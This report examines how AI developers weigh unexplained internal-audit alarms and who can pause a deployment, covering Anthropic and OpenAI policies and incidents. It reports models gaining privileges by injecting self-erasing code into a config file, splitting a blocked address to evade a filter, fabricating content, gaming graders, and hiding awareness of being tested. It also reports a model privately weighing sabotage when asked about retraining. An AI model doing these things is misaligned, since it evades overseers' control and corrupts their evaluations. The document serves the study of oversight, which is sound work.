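Second reviews are the best option at either probability, so the auditors and testers don't have to agree on the catch rate. They beat an unrestricted release above a probability of about 0.7%, and a full hold beats them only above 18%. But these results assume the second reviewer catches what the candidate leaves out. If the second reviewer were an earlier model with the same habit and averted only 8 units of harm, the expected loss at 13% would be 1.66, and a full hold would be better.

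Irreversible harm changes the answer because a developer can lift a hold later but can't undo some kinds of damage. Suppose the flaw would cause 20 units of harm in 99 cases out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. The average harm is then about 120 units, and a full hold is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 0.8%. If second reviews still averted three quarters of the harm, a full hold would be slightly better than second reviews even at a 3.5% chance of a flaw. The form of release also matters because a developer can't recall published model weights.

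Anyone can justify any hold by imagining a large enough disaster, so people who cite a possible disaster should have to explain how the flaw could lead to it. In the hypothetical case, the flaw might lead to a hidden hole in the software that guards the company's servers. The developer could then keep the candidate away from that code and treat the remaining harm as reversible.

The chance to learn more can also justify a short hold when a long one would not be worthwhile. Suppose another week of investigation adds 0.1 units of loss from delay and has a 60% chance of exposing a real flaw, with no risk of wrongly flagging a sound model. If the developer otherwise planned an unrestricted release at 3.5%, the extra week would cut its expected loss from 0.70 to about 0.40. With second reviews in place, the extra week would not help, because the expected loss would be 0.28 without it and about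 0.29 with it.

Further investigation is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If the only choices are an unrestricted release and a full hold, a developer who puts the chance of a flaw at 13% is already holding the model. If another search that would catch a fifth of the remaining flawed models finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 10%, still above the 5% threshold. Getting below the threshold would take five such searches, each able to catch flaws the earlier ones missed, and a model that recognized the first search as a test would probably recognize the fifth.

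### Four default rules

Developers rarely have time to settle every number before a launch, so they need a default. For a rough comparison, they can use the models from the base-rate example that trip the alarm and pass their tests. There are 513 such models with the stronger tests, 18 of them flawed, and 567 with the weaker tests, 72 of them flawed.

| Default rule | Total loss, tests catch 80% | Total loss, tests catch 20% | Main failure |
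| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop until explained | 513 | 567 | Sound models may never get an explanation |
| Release unless reproduced | 360 | 1,440 | Flaws that tests can't provoke go straight into use |
| Restrict in proportion to risk, here with second reviews | 141 | 417 | The developer can adjust its estimates to suit the launch |
| Follow an earlier commitment | Depends on the commitment | Depends on the commitment | The trigger may not fit, or the developer may rewrite it |

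Stopping a deployment until someone explains the alarm makes sense if the possible harm is extreme and alarms usually get explained. At present they often don't, and 495 of the stopped models in this example are sound. The loss could also be much higher than the table shows, since a hold that lasts for years causes a loss of more than 1 unit.

Releasing unless testers reproduce the problem is the less burdensome of these two rules when the tests are strong, but it gives the audit's warning no weight when the audit is most needed, because a model that behaves well only under observation will pass. The rule also depends on people noticing bad behavior when it happens. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic overlooked its models' attacks on real websites during cybersecurity exercises until events at OpenAI prompted a review of past runs.

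Of the three rules with figures, proportional restriction has the lowest loss, but it depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. A team under pressure to launch can choose 3.5% over 13%, or value the harm at 10 units instead of 20, and defend either choice. The restrictions can then shrink a little at every meeting without anyone deciding to ignore the alarm.

A developer that commits to a response before seeing an audit's result has much less freedom to choose one afterward. Konrad and colleagues want developers to document the triggers, who decides, and how long they have to act. Mowshowitz thinks developers should honor such thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release will find reasons why it shouldn't count. But he expects that a leading developer in this position would change the threshold or find another way around it. Some flexibility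 is necessary, since developers that could never relax a rule would write only weak ones. A promise to stop when an audit flags a model also gives a developer a reason to run fewer audits, or to train the model until the audit no longer flags it.

The best default is probably to restrict the model in proportion to the alarm, though this is an inference and no study has compared these rules in practice. Before the audit, the developer would decide which permissions a model loses at each level of alarm, how long the restrictions last, and what evidence would justify lifting them. It would stop the deployment entirely only if the alarm concerned harm it could neither reverse nor block by less drastic means.

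Under such a commitment, the hypothetical lead auditor recommends releasing the candidate without permission to merge and with a second review of all its code. The product team replies that customers won't pay for reviews they have to repeat, and asks for an unrestricted release.

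## Who can pause a deployment or override a pause?

Neither the hypothetical lead auditor nor the product team can overrule the other, so someone senior to both has to decide whether to pause the deployment. That person is usually also responsible for the launch.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules about who can pause a deployment or override a pause. Neither company lists an internal alarm that testers couldn't reproduce as a reason to stop a deployment. Most of their triggers are capability levels, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks without help, or incidents that have already happened. An auditor with 21 unexplained readings would have to persuade somebody to use a more general power. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research comes closest to an exception, because a reading of a model's activations can start a process that stops a job within about an hour.

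### Anthropic's formal route

The main rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop and deploy. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

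The board and the trust must also approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, which is an argument that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The extra approval depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes, not on the size of the danger. If the hypothetical developer followed the same rule and argued that customers would otherwise use a rival's equally flawed reviewer, the board would have to agree. If it argued that the "concealment" alarm was probably false, the chief executive and the officer could decide without the board.

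Anthropic does not specify what happens if those two disagree. Approving deployment decisions is one of the officer's listed duties, which suggests that either of them can block a release by withholding approval. The officer's veto would be fragile, though, because the policy has no rule on who appoints or may dismiss the officer. The board does have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

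An auditor with a single alarm also faces a timing problem, because Risk Reports do not accompany each release. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate risk analysis for a new public model only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For an internal model, it must do so only if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A public model that set off an alarm but was no more capable than its predecessor would not clearly require a separate analysis.

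The threshold closest to the hypothetical case covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on a system, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and can't dismiss the possibility of sabotage with lasting, catastrophic consequences. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen, using evidence such as code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model can act covertly, and signs that it isn't inclined to deceive. An internal alarm could undermine the evidence about the model's inclinations, but Anthropic gives no rule for how much the alarm should count. Anthropic also describes this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow it alone.

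Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

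These promises are weaker than the company's earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic once agreed to pause development when it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument against halting all frontier work unilaterally, but a much weaker one against withholding one permission from one model, which would hardly change the company's competitive position.

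### Anthropic's informal route

Staff are more likely to report an odd reading through the informal route, on Slack. The researchers who check flagged transcripts each week also pass on the most worrying ones. Anthropic expects a suitable investigation to lead to actions such as undoing the damage, adding a security patch, or changing the training process. Its description of this route does not specify a decision-maker, a deadline, or a point at which a finding must reach the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

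Informality has some advantages. Engineers can fix a fault without waiting for a committee. People also do most of the investigating, partly face to face, and Anthropic thinks this would make it hard for a model to tamper with the process unnoticed. It also says an investigation might lead to changes in training even when the evidence is ambiguous.

Under that last possibility, an unreproduced alarm would have some effect on a future model, but nobody would have decided whether the current one should keep its permissions. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was better in this respect because research leadership had to consider a recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block. A developer could connect the two routes with a rule, such as sending any alarm still unexplained after five working days to a named decision-maker. This rule is a suggestion, and Anthropic has not published one like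 it.

### OpenAI's formal route

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

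In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee may delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee could therefore hold a release even if leadership rejected the advisory group's advice to restrict the model, provided that somebody told the committee about the alarm in time.

OpenAI added another document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model:

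| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive or evade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reliably complete complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations that testers prompt heavily |
| 2 | Match an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beat the best experts at most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

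These tiers measure ability, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The hypothetical "concealment" alarm is instead about whether the model actually hides problems. A candidate in the lowest tier could still leave flaws out of its reviews.

Two other provisions could be more useful to an auditor. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out. If it extended this caution to a model's inclinations, which it has not done, it would restrict a model that set off an alarm nobody could explain. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Before the audit begins, an auditor could ask OpenAI to list an unexplained internal alarm as one of those conditions.

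The framework also describes an incident response plan. Reports of possible incidents may come from automated monitoring, employees, users or regulators. Staff then decide whether the report qualifies as an incident, grade its severity and notify the right teams, which investigate and can act to contain it. OpenAI does not explain in the framework whether an audit reading would qualify if the model had not misbehaved. If it would not, staff could screen out the alarm at the first step.

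### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, and the reasons it gave were about what the models had done or could do:

| Date | Main reason | What OpenAI stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | The breach of Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 7 | Possible critical hacking ability in Astra | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
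| August 18 (announced) | Both of the above, and rapid research progress | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer |
| September 20 | A research model reached the internet | Some training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models, for 11 days |
| September 28 (announced) | Poor results on alignment tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

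The August 7 decision shows how a trigger written in advance can work. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before, based on recent tests and expert judgment, that it couldn't rule this out for Astra. It then paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. Fortune reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused any AI development for safety reasons.

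Nobody had to prove that Astra was dangerous, because OpenAI had set the threshold years earlier and its staff were willing to count "cannot rule out" as crossing it. There is no such threshold for a flag from an internal audit.

The cause of the longer pause in August was less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach, the Astra results and fast progress in the company's research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that misalignment may have been the main reason. If so, OpenAI could in principle have found the misalignment with white-box tools, but it did not cite any reading of a model's internals as grounds for the pause.

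OpenAI's September release decision is the nearest precedent for the hypothetical case, because it depended on how a model tended to behave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more often dishonest with users about its actions. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the release or canceled it.

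Researchers' worries about deception can stop a launch at OpenAI shortly before the planned date. But those researchers could cite test results, while the hypothetical auditors have only their audit's readings because the candidate model passed its tests.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause. That is hard to accept at face value, given that Anthropic's own models had broken into real systems during misconfigured exercises. Axios also notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

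### Stopping a job that is already running

OpenAI has let the people who respond to alerts decide whether to stop a model that may be breaking out of its test environment. That decision can't wait for days of debate, as a decision to hold a release can.

The process described in August starts with activation classifiers, which read a model's activations at every token it produces. If one fires, the case goes to automated investigators that need more compute. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces the activity.

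If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It would favor the auditor in the hypothetical code reviewer case, because nobody has shown that the 21 alarms are false. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's investigators look for bad conduct after the classifier fires, so probably no one would be paged about a reading with nothing suspicious around it. A short pause also loses far less value than a delayed launch. If stopping a job for a few hours lost 0.01 units of value and could prevent 1 unit of harm, it would be worthwhile at any chance of real danger above 1%, whereas the threshold for a full hold on the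 hypothetical release is 5%.

An incident a month later showed that a clear rule is not enough. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on September 20 a research model in training used a mistake in the network's DNS settings (DNS translates website names into addresses) to get limited access to the internet. It used this access to query a public chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

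The reviewer knew about the problem, but OpenAI explained that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should be stopped at all. If the alert had the highest priority, the team exceeded its 30-minute limit by about two hours. A developer can prevent this confusion by telling whoever acknowledges an alert that they must also decide whether to stop the job, and that they may stop it without asking anyone.

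OpenAI has since changed the technical side of pausing a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends a request with the ID, and Control Room refuses all further output. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system uses stored authorizations to handle heavy traffic.

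The shutdown does not depend on the job's own code, because researchers change that code too often for it to hold a critical safeguard. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission to produce output. Jobs therefore stop by default when something breaks, which is the reverse of what happened in September.

Each research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would help an auditor because an unexplained alarm is an obvious gap in a safety case, and whoever approved the case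 would have to accept the gap openly or ask for more work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, with a review before each move. OpenAI confines models to sandboxes during research. Once employees start using a model, it may gain access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so the company relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. The review before internal use is therefore a good time to consider an internal alarm. In the hypothetical case, the alarm came after that review, when the candidate was already reviewing the company's code.

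### How the decision rights compare

The two companies assign the main roles as follows:

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigates | Staff experts, or whoever takes up a report on Slack | Incident response teams, and the teams that answer urgent alerts |
| Recommends | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, or the alerted teams for an urgent pause |
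| Can block or reverse | Board and trust, when their approval is necessary | Board's safety committee, which can delay a release |
| Only informed | Board and trust, in all other cases | No body; the board's committee has an oversight role |
| Acts on an unreproduced internal finding | No stated trigger | No stated trigger, though a reading can start an investigation |

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. A general release had to wait until a governance body judged the safety case adequate. The thresholds concerned what a model could do, including how well it could reason about undermining human control, and none referred to warning signs found in the model's internals. A committee makes it harder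 for one person to push a release through to meet a launch target, but it also obscures who is responsible for a bad decision.

None of these arrangements settles who may lift a restriction once the initial concern has subsided. OpenAI announced in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The condition is reasonable, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it.

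Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is replacing much of its approach. OpenAI could use the change to fill some of these gaps, for example by deciding which readings must reach the Safety Advisory Group even when no one has found misconduct.

### Governments

A government can stop a model that its developer wants to release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, ask the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

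The Act lets the Commission ask for measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. An alarm that no one has reproduced would have trouble meeting that standard, because the Commission's staff would have to trust a detector they had not built, on a model that had shown no misbehavior. Greenblatt expects such evidence to fail inside a company for much the same reason.

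Companies have begun to organize their oversight around these rules. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risks under the Frontier Governance Framework, so a second board could hear about an audit flag.

In June 2026 the United States government issued an export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. The order shows that officials can remove a model quickly without a law written for AI safety. Such an order is a poor fit for a case like the hypothetical one, where the auditor wants to remove a single permission and keep the rest of the product.

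Other proposals would give governments more specific powers. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. PYMNTS reported that in September, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked policymakers to place auditors inside frontier companies and set concrete safety requirements. An auditor who worked inside a company but answered to someone else could raise an alarm without depending on its executives for a job, but the law would determine whether that auditor could also stop a release.

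ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over what he alleges are 80 incidents showing a loss of control. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit moves too slowly to decide a launch, but the prospect of one may change how executives weigh a warning, since the warning could later become evidence against them.

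### When the decision-maker also answers for the launch

Bonta's accusation concerns a conflict of interest that any developer would have. The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also answer to investors and customers for releasing it on time. Axios reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, although another investor found the company's warnings credible.

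This matters even if the executive is honest. On the earlier figures, someone who counts all the harm would impose the full hold whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%. An executive might count only a quarter of the harm if most of it would fall on customers and other outsiders. The hold would then seem worthwhile to them only above 20%, so they would release the model without one even at the auditors' estimate of 13%.

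This bias is less likely to change the decision when a restriction causes only a small loss. In the earlier example, second reviews cause a loss of 0.1 units and prevent 15 units of harm if the model is flawed, so an executive who counted a quarter of the harm would still require them at a 3.5% chance of a flaw. But suppose the product team is right about its customers, and the reviews actually cause a loss of 0.3 units. At 3.5%, someone who counts all the harm would still choose second reviews, with an expected total loss of about 0.48 units, against 0.70 for an unrestricted release. The executive who counts a quarter of the harm would put those totals at about 0.34 and 0.18, and would side with the product team.

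A conflict of interest can also affect the evidence before anyone makes a decision. An executive who controls the auditors' budget can give them a week when they need a month, then point out that they found nothing. The auditors may learn to raise only findings they expect to be accepted, which would exclude most alarms that haven't been reproduced.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is some evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always win. The company shelved a model shortly before its planned launch, and it acknowledges that its new security requirements caused great cost and delay to its frontier research. But it was already under public scrutiny because of its security incidents, and the model's problems were visible in tests. It would be easier to ignore a warning that outsiders didn't know about and tests hadn't confirmed.

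### Should a safety officer have a veto?

One remedy is to give a safety officer the power to block a release. The officer would have no launch target to meet, could act without waiting for a committee, and would not need to persuade anyone who stood to lose money. A mistaken hold is easier to undo than the damage from a hidden flaw. Auditors would also have more reason to report ambiguous evidence if they knew that one person could act on it.

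The officer would have biases too. People notice an accident that happens under the officer, but they rarely notice the benefits that customers lose during an unnecessary delay. An officer who counted only a quarter of the losses from delay would impose the hypothetical full hold whenever the chance of a flaw was above 1.25%. That includes a 3.5% chance, at which a neutral person would not impose a full hold.

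A simple example shows when a veto would help. Take the models from the base-rate example that trip the alarm and pass their tests, and suppose that an executive working alone would release 40% of the flawed ones and wrongly hold 5% of the sound ones. A safety officer would release 30% of the flawed ones and wrongly hold 20% of the sound ones. If both must approve, and their mistakes are independent, they release only 12% of the flawed models, but they wrongly hold 24% of the sound ones. With 20 units of harm for each flawed release and 1 unit of loss for each hold, the totals are:

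| Who must approve | Total loss, tests catch 80% | Total loss, tests catch 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive alone | 180 | 644 |
| Executive and safety officer | 178 | 355 |

The veto cuts the loss nearly in half when the behavioral tests are weak, but it makes almost no difference when they are strong, because few flawed models pass them. It is therefore most valuable for alarms about concealment and evaluation awareness, the flaws that tests are most likely to miss.

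The benefit disappears if the officer copies the executive's judgment. An executive who can choose, pay and dismiss the officer may end up with someone who rarely objects, and the company would then appear to have a check without being protected by it. A veto could also encourage executives to stop thinking about safety themselves, assuming the officer would catch any problem. Or they might give the auditors less access, so that fewer alarms reached the officer.

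A temporary veto keeps most of the advantages. The safety officer could restrict a model for a fixed period, and only a board committee with no direct responsibility for the launch could lift the restriction early. If the committee corrected every mistaken veto within a week, at a loss of 0.1 units each, and upheld every correct one, the total loss would fall to about 93 with the stronger tests and 270 with the weaker ones. No real committee would be that accurate, but even a fairly good one would reduce the time that sound models spend on hold, which is the main drawback of a veto.

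This design is an inference, and no developer has published results from using it. Parts of it already exist. Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's board committee can delay a release. A developer would need to add protection for the officer, a time limit, and a right for the auditor to speak directly to the committee. The restriction should stay in place if the committee doesn't meet in time.

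Suppose the hypothetical developer had adopted these rules before the audit and had given the lead auditor the safety officer's power. The auditor restricts the candidate for 30 days, and the product team appeals. After hearing both sides, the board committee lets the candidate launch, but without permission to merge and with second reviews of all code. It also asks the product team to measure how many customers the second reviews drive away.

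## What have developers done when their own internal audits raised concerns?

Since April 2026, Anthropic has published detailed cases in which internal readings of a model raised concerns. It investigated the readings, fixed some training problems and added new tests, but an internal reading alone did not stop a release in any of these cases.

Some of the cases are mismatches, in which the readings pointed to something that the model's words and actions did not show. In others, the model had visibly misbehaved, and the readings only helped researchers understand why. Only the mismatches show how a developer responds to internal evidence alone.

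### Mythos Preview and the 29% figure

In April, Anthropic reported signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral suite that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested. In this suite, an AI investigator stages conversations with the model. An automated judge first removed transcripts where the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Researchers then ran the activation verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, because the model often stores information there about the reply it is about to write. They counted descriptions that referred to a simulation or a safety evaluation.

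The measured rate of evaluation awareness depends on whether one counts turns, branches or full investigations. An investigation can have several branches because the investigator sometimes restarts the conversation or returns to an earlier point. About 29% of branches showed unstated awareness of being evaluated. Awareness of any kind appeared in 7.6% of individual turns and in more than half of full investigations. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be partly due to open discussion of evaluation near the end of some investigations.

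The model often behaved well while the verbalizer's output referred to a test. In one scenario, a simulated user asked the model, playing a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market, to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. In another, the model noticed hints of suicide in a routine banking request and offered crisis-line resources, while the output described an assistant being graded against a rubric. Neither transcript shows how the model would have treated a user it believed was real.

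Anthropic judged the rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its stated reasons did not include the 29% finding, and the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

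### Was 29% low enough?

There is a good case for Anthropic's judgment. False alarms probably explain little of the 29%, since the verbalizer found awareness in at most about 1.5% of real coding sessions. Testers also saw how the model behaved in the other 71% of branches, where it apparently wasn't aware of being tested. If its good behavior had depended on that awareness, it should have behaved badly in some of those branches.

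However, an average doesn't show where the suspicion occurs. Anthropic found particularly high rates in scenarios about shutdown, about agents with great autonomy in high-stakes situations, and about agents that discover something unethical or dangerous, which is where a hidden flaw would matter most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 branches test such situations, and the model is suspicious in 80 of them and in 210 of the other 900. The overall rate is 29%, but testers have only 20 high-stakes branches without suspicion. If nothing goes wrong in those 20, the true failure rate there could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Counting all 710 branches without suspicion, again with no failures, would put the limit at about 0.4%.

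Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that made the model suspicious and the rest. That is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios also differ in how strongly they tempt the model. A better test would compare branches of the same scenario in which the model did and did not become suspicious.

The verbalizer may also have missed some suspicion, because researchers read it at one token per turn and could not classify another 9.4% of turns. The LessWrong essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in a later model, and that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. The second concern also applies here, because Anthropic built the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

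Steering doesn't fully answer these doubts. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, the model's deception scores barely changed. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that the same kind of steering reduced that earlier model's stated awareness but had little effect on its unstated awareness. A steered model may therefore still suspect it is being tested after it stops saying so.

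Anthropic's August Risk Report took a similar view to the April card, arguing that evaluation awareness only partly undermines alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replied that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This is the strongest objection to the 29% judgment, because a dangerously misaligned model has more reason to change its behavior when it suspects a test. The finding was tolerable evidence about common flaws but much weaker evidence about a rare flaw that depends on the model believing the stakes are real.

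### Grader awareness

In a few training episodes, Mythos Preview appeared to reason, without writing it down, about how a grader would score its work. In one, it was told to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of the script. The verbalizer's output described the variable as a marker meant to signal compliance to checkers.

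A reader could have caught the false label without an internal tool, so the tool's reading mainly suggested a motive. The same is true of the episode in which the model deleted a broken test file. The instructions in that episode had also stated that most of the model's reward came from making failing tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether the private reasoning affected the model's output in either case.

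For Mythos 5, Anthropic studied grader awareness more systematically. Researchers ran a verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each of many coding transcripts. They separated passive awareness, in which the model registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how to satisfy the grader. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in training environments whose graders Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. In those environments, both kinds became more common as training went on, and the model almost never mentioned either in its text.

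The researchers then steered against grader awareness. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward, which suggests that training had encouraged these habits because graders scored them well. The substance of its code changed little, and no serious misconduct appeared. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of internal use.

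Anthropic concluded that the results were no cause for concern about the model's alignment and made no changes to training in direct response, although it thought developers should keep monitoring grader awareness. This was a reasonable decision about the habits it measured, but it left open the more important question of whether grader awareness makes the model exploit its tasks more. Anthropic describes, but did not run, an experiment that would test this by steering the model toward grader awareness. The study also used a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released.

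### Cover-ups that people could already see

The concealment readings from early versions of Mythos Preview are a different kind of evidence, because the model's conduct was already suspicious. In one internal coding session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with the missing privileges by injecting it into a configuration file, and called this approach "sneaky". It then designed the code to erase itself after running. In a code comment, it gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

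The readings made the innocent explanation less likely. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the erasure, and the verbalizer's output described "cleanup to avoid detection". In the episode with the leaked database answer, the model's written reasoning already showed it trying not to look suspicious, so the readings added less evidence.

Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none in the final version of the model. It had adjusted training several times with the broader pattern of reckless behavior in mind. It also urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. Anthropic would have had reason to do all of this even without any readings of the model's internals.

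These cases also do not show that the same features could be used to find cover-ups nobody has noticed. Researchers would first need to know how often the features activate when a model deletes temporary files for ordinary reasons.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June and released the same underlying model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5. It had expanded its white-box monitoring considerably. In April it had described periodic samples of training transcripts, but for Mythos 5 it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. An AI investigator then used a natural language autoencoder on the worrying transcripts to look for conflicts between the model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

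| What the model did | What the verbalizer's output described |
| --- | --- |
| Split a blocked web address into pieces and called this a check of the network | A trick to get past the filter |
| Described an image that was missing from the conversation | Fabrication |
| Used a reference solution it found in the code's history and presented the choice as ordinary engineering | An effort to make matching the grader look like good practice |
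| Ended an exhaustive search after one tool call, with 2.43 million tokens left | Worry about running out of tokens |
| Calmly refused consent to retraining and promised not to sabotage anything | Weighing sabotage, with the company as an adversary |

In the first four cases, a careful reader could have found a problem in the work, such as the disguised address or the abandoned search. The retraining case is closer to that of the hypothetical code reviewer, because the model's conduct was acceptable and only the internal reading was alarming.

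Anthropic warned against treating that reading as the model's real position. The investigator had built the conversation around the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, so the verbalizer could have picked up those themes even if the model had not adopted them. Anthropic added that its audits had found no serious resistance or sabotage. Still, it thought the reading suggested some gap between the model's internal and outward reactions.

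In effect, Anthropic released the model because nobody had reproduced the problem in its behavior. The extra safeguards on Fable 5 addressed other risks, mainly misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The reading came from a single contrived conversation, which is weaker evidence than the hypothetical auditors' 21 alarms.

Evaluation awareness was harder to dismiss. Anthropic measured it in Mythos 5 with probes, a verbalizer and follow-up questions to the model about how likely a transcript was to come from a test. All three methods found high rates in the behavioral suite but agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed it. When testers built scenarios from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as for real use, but the other two methods still found markedly more awareness. An auditor using only probes would have concluded that these tests looked real to the model.

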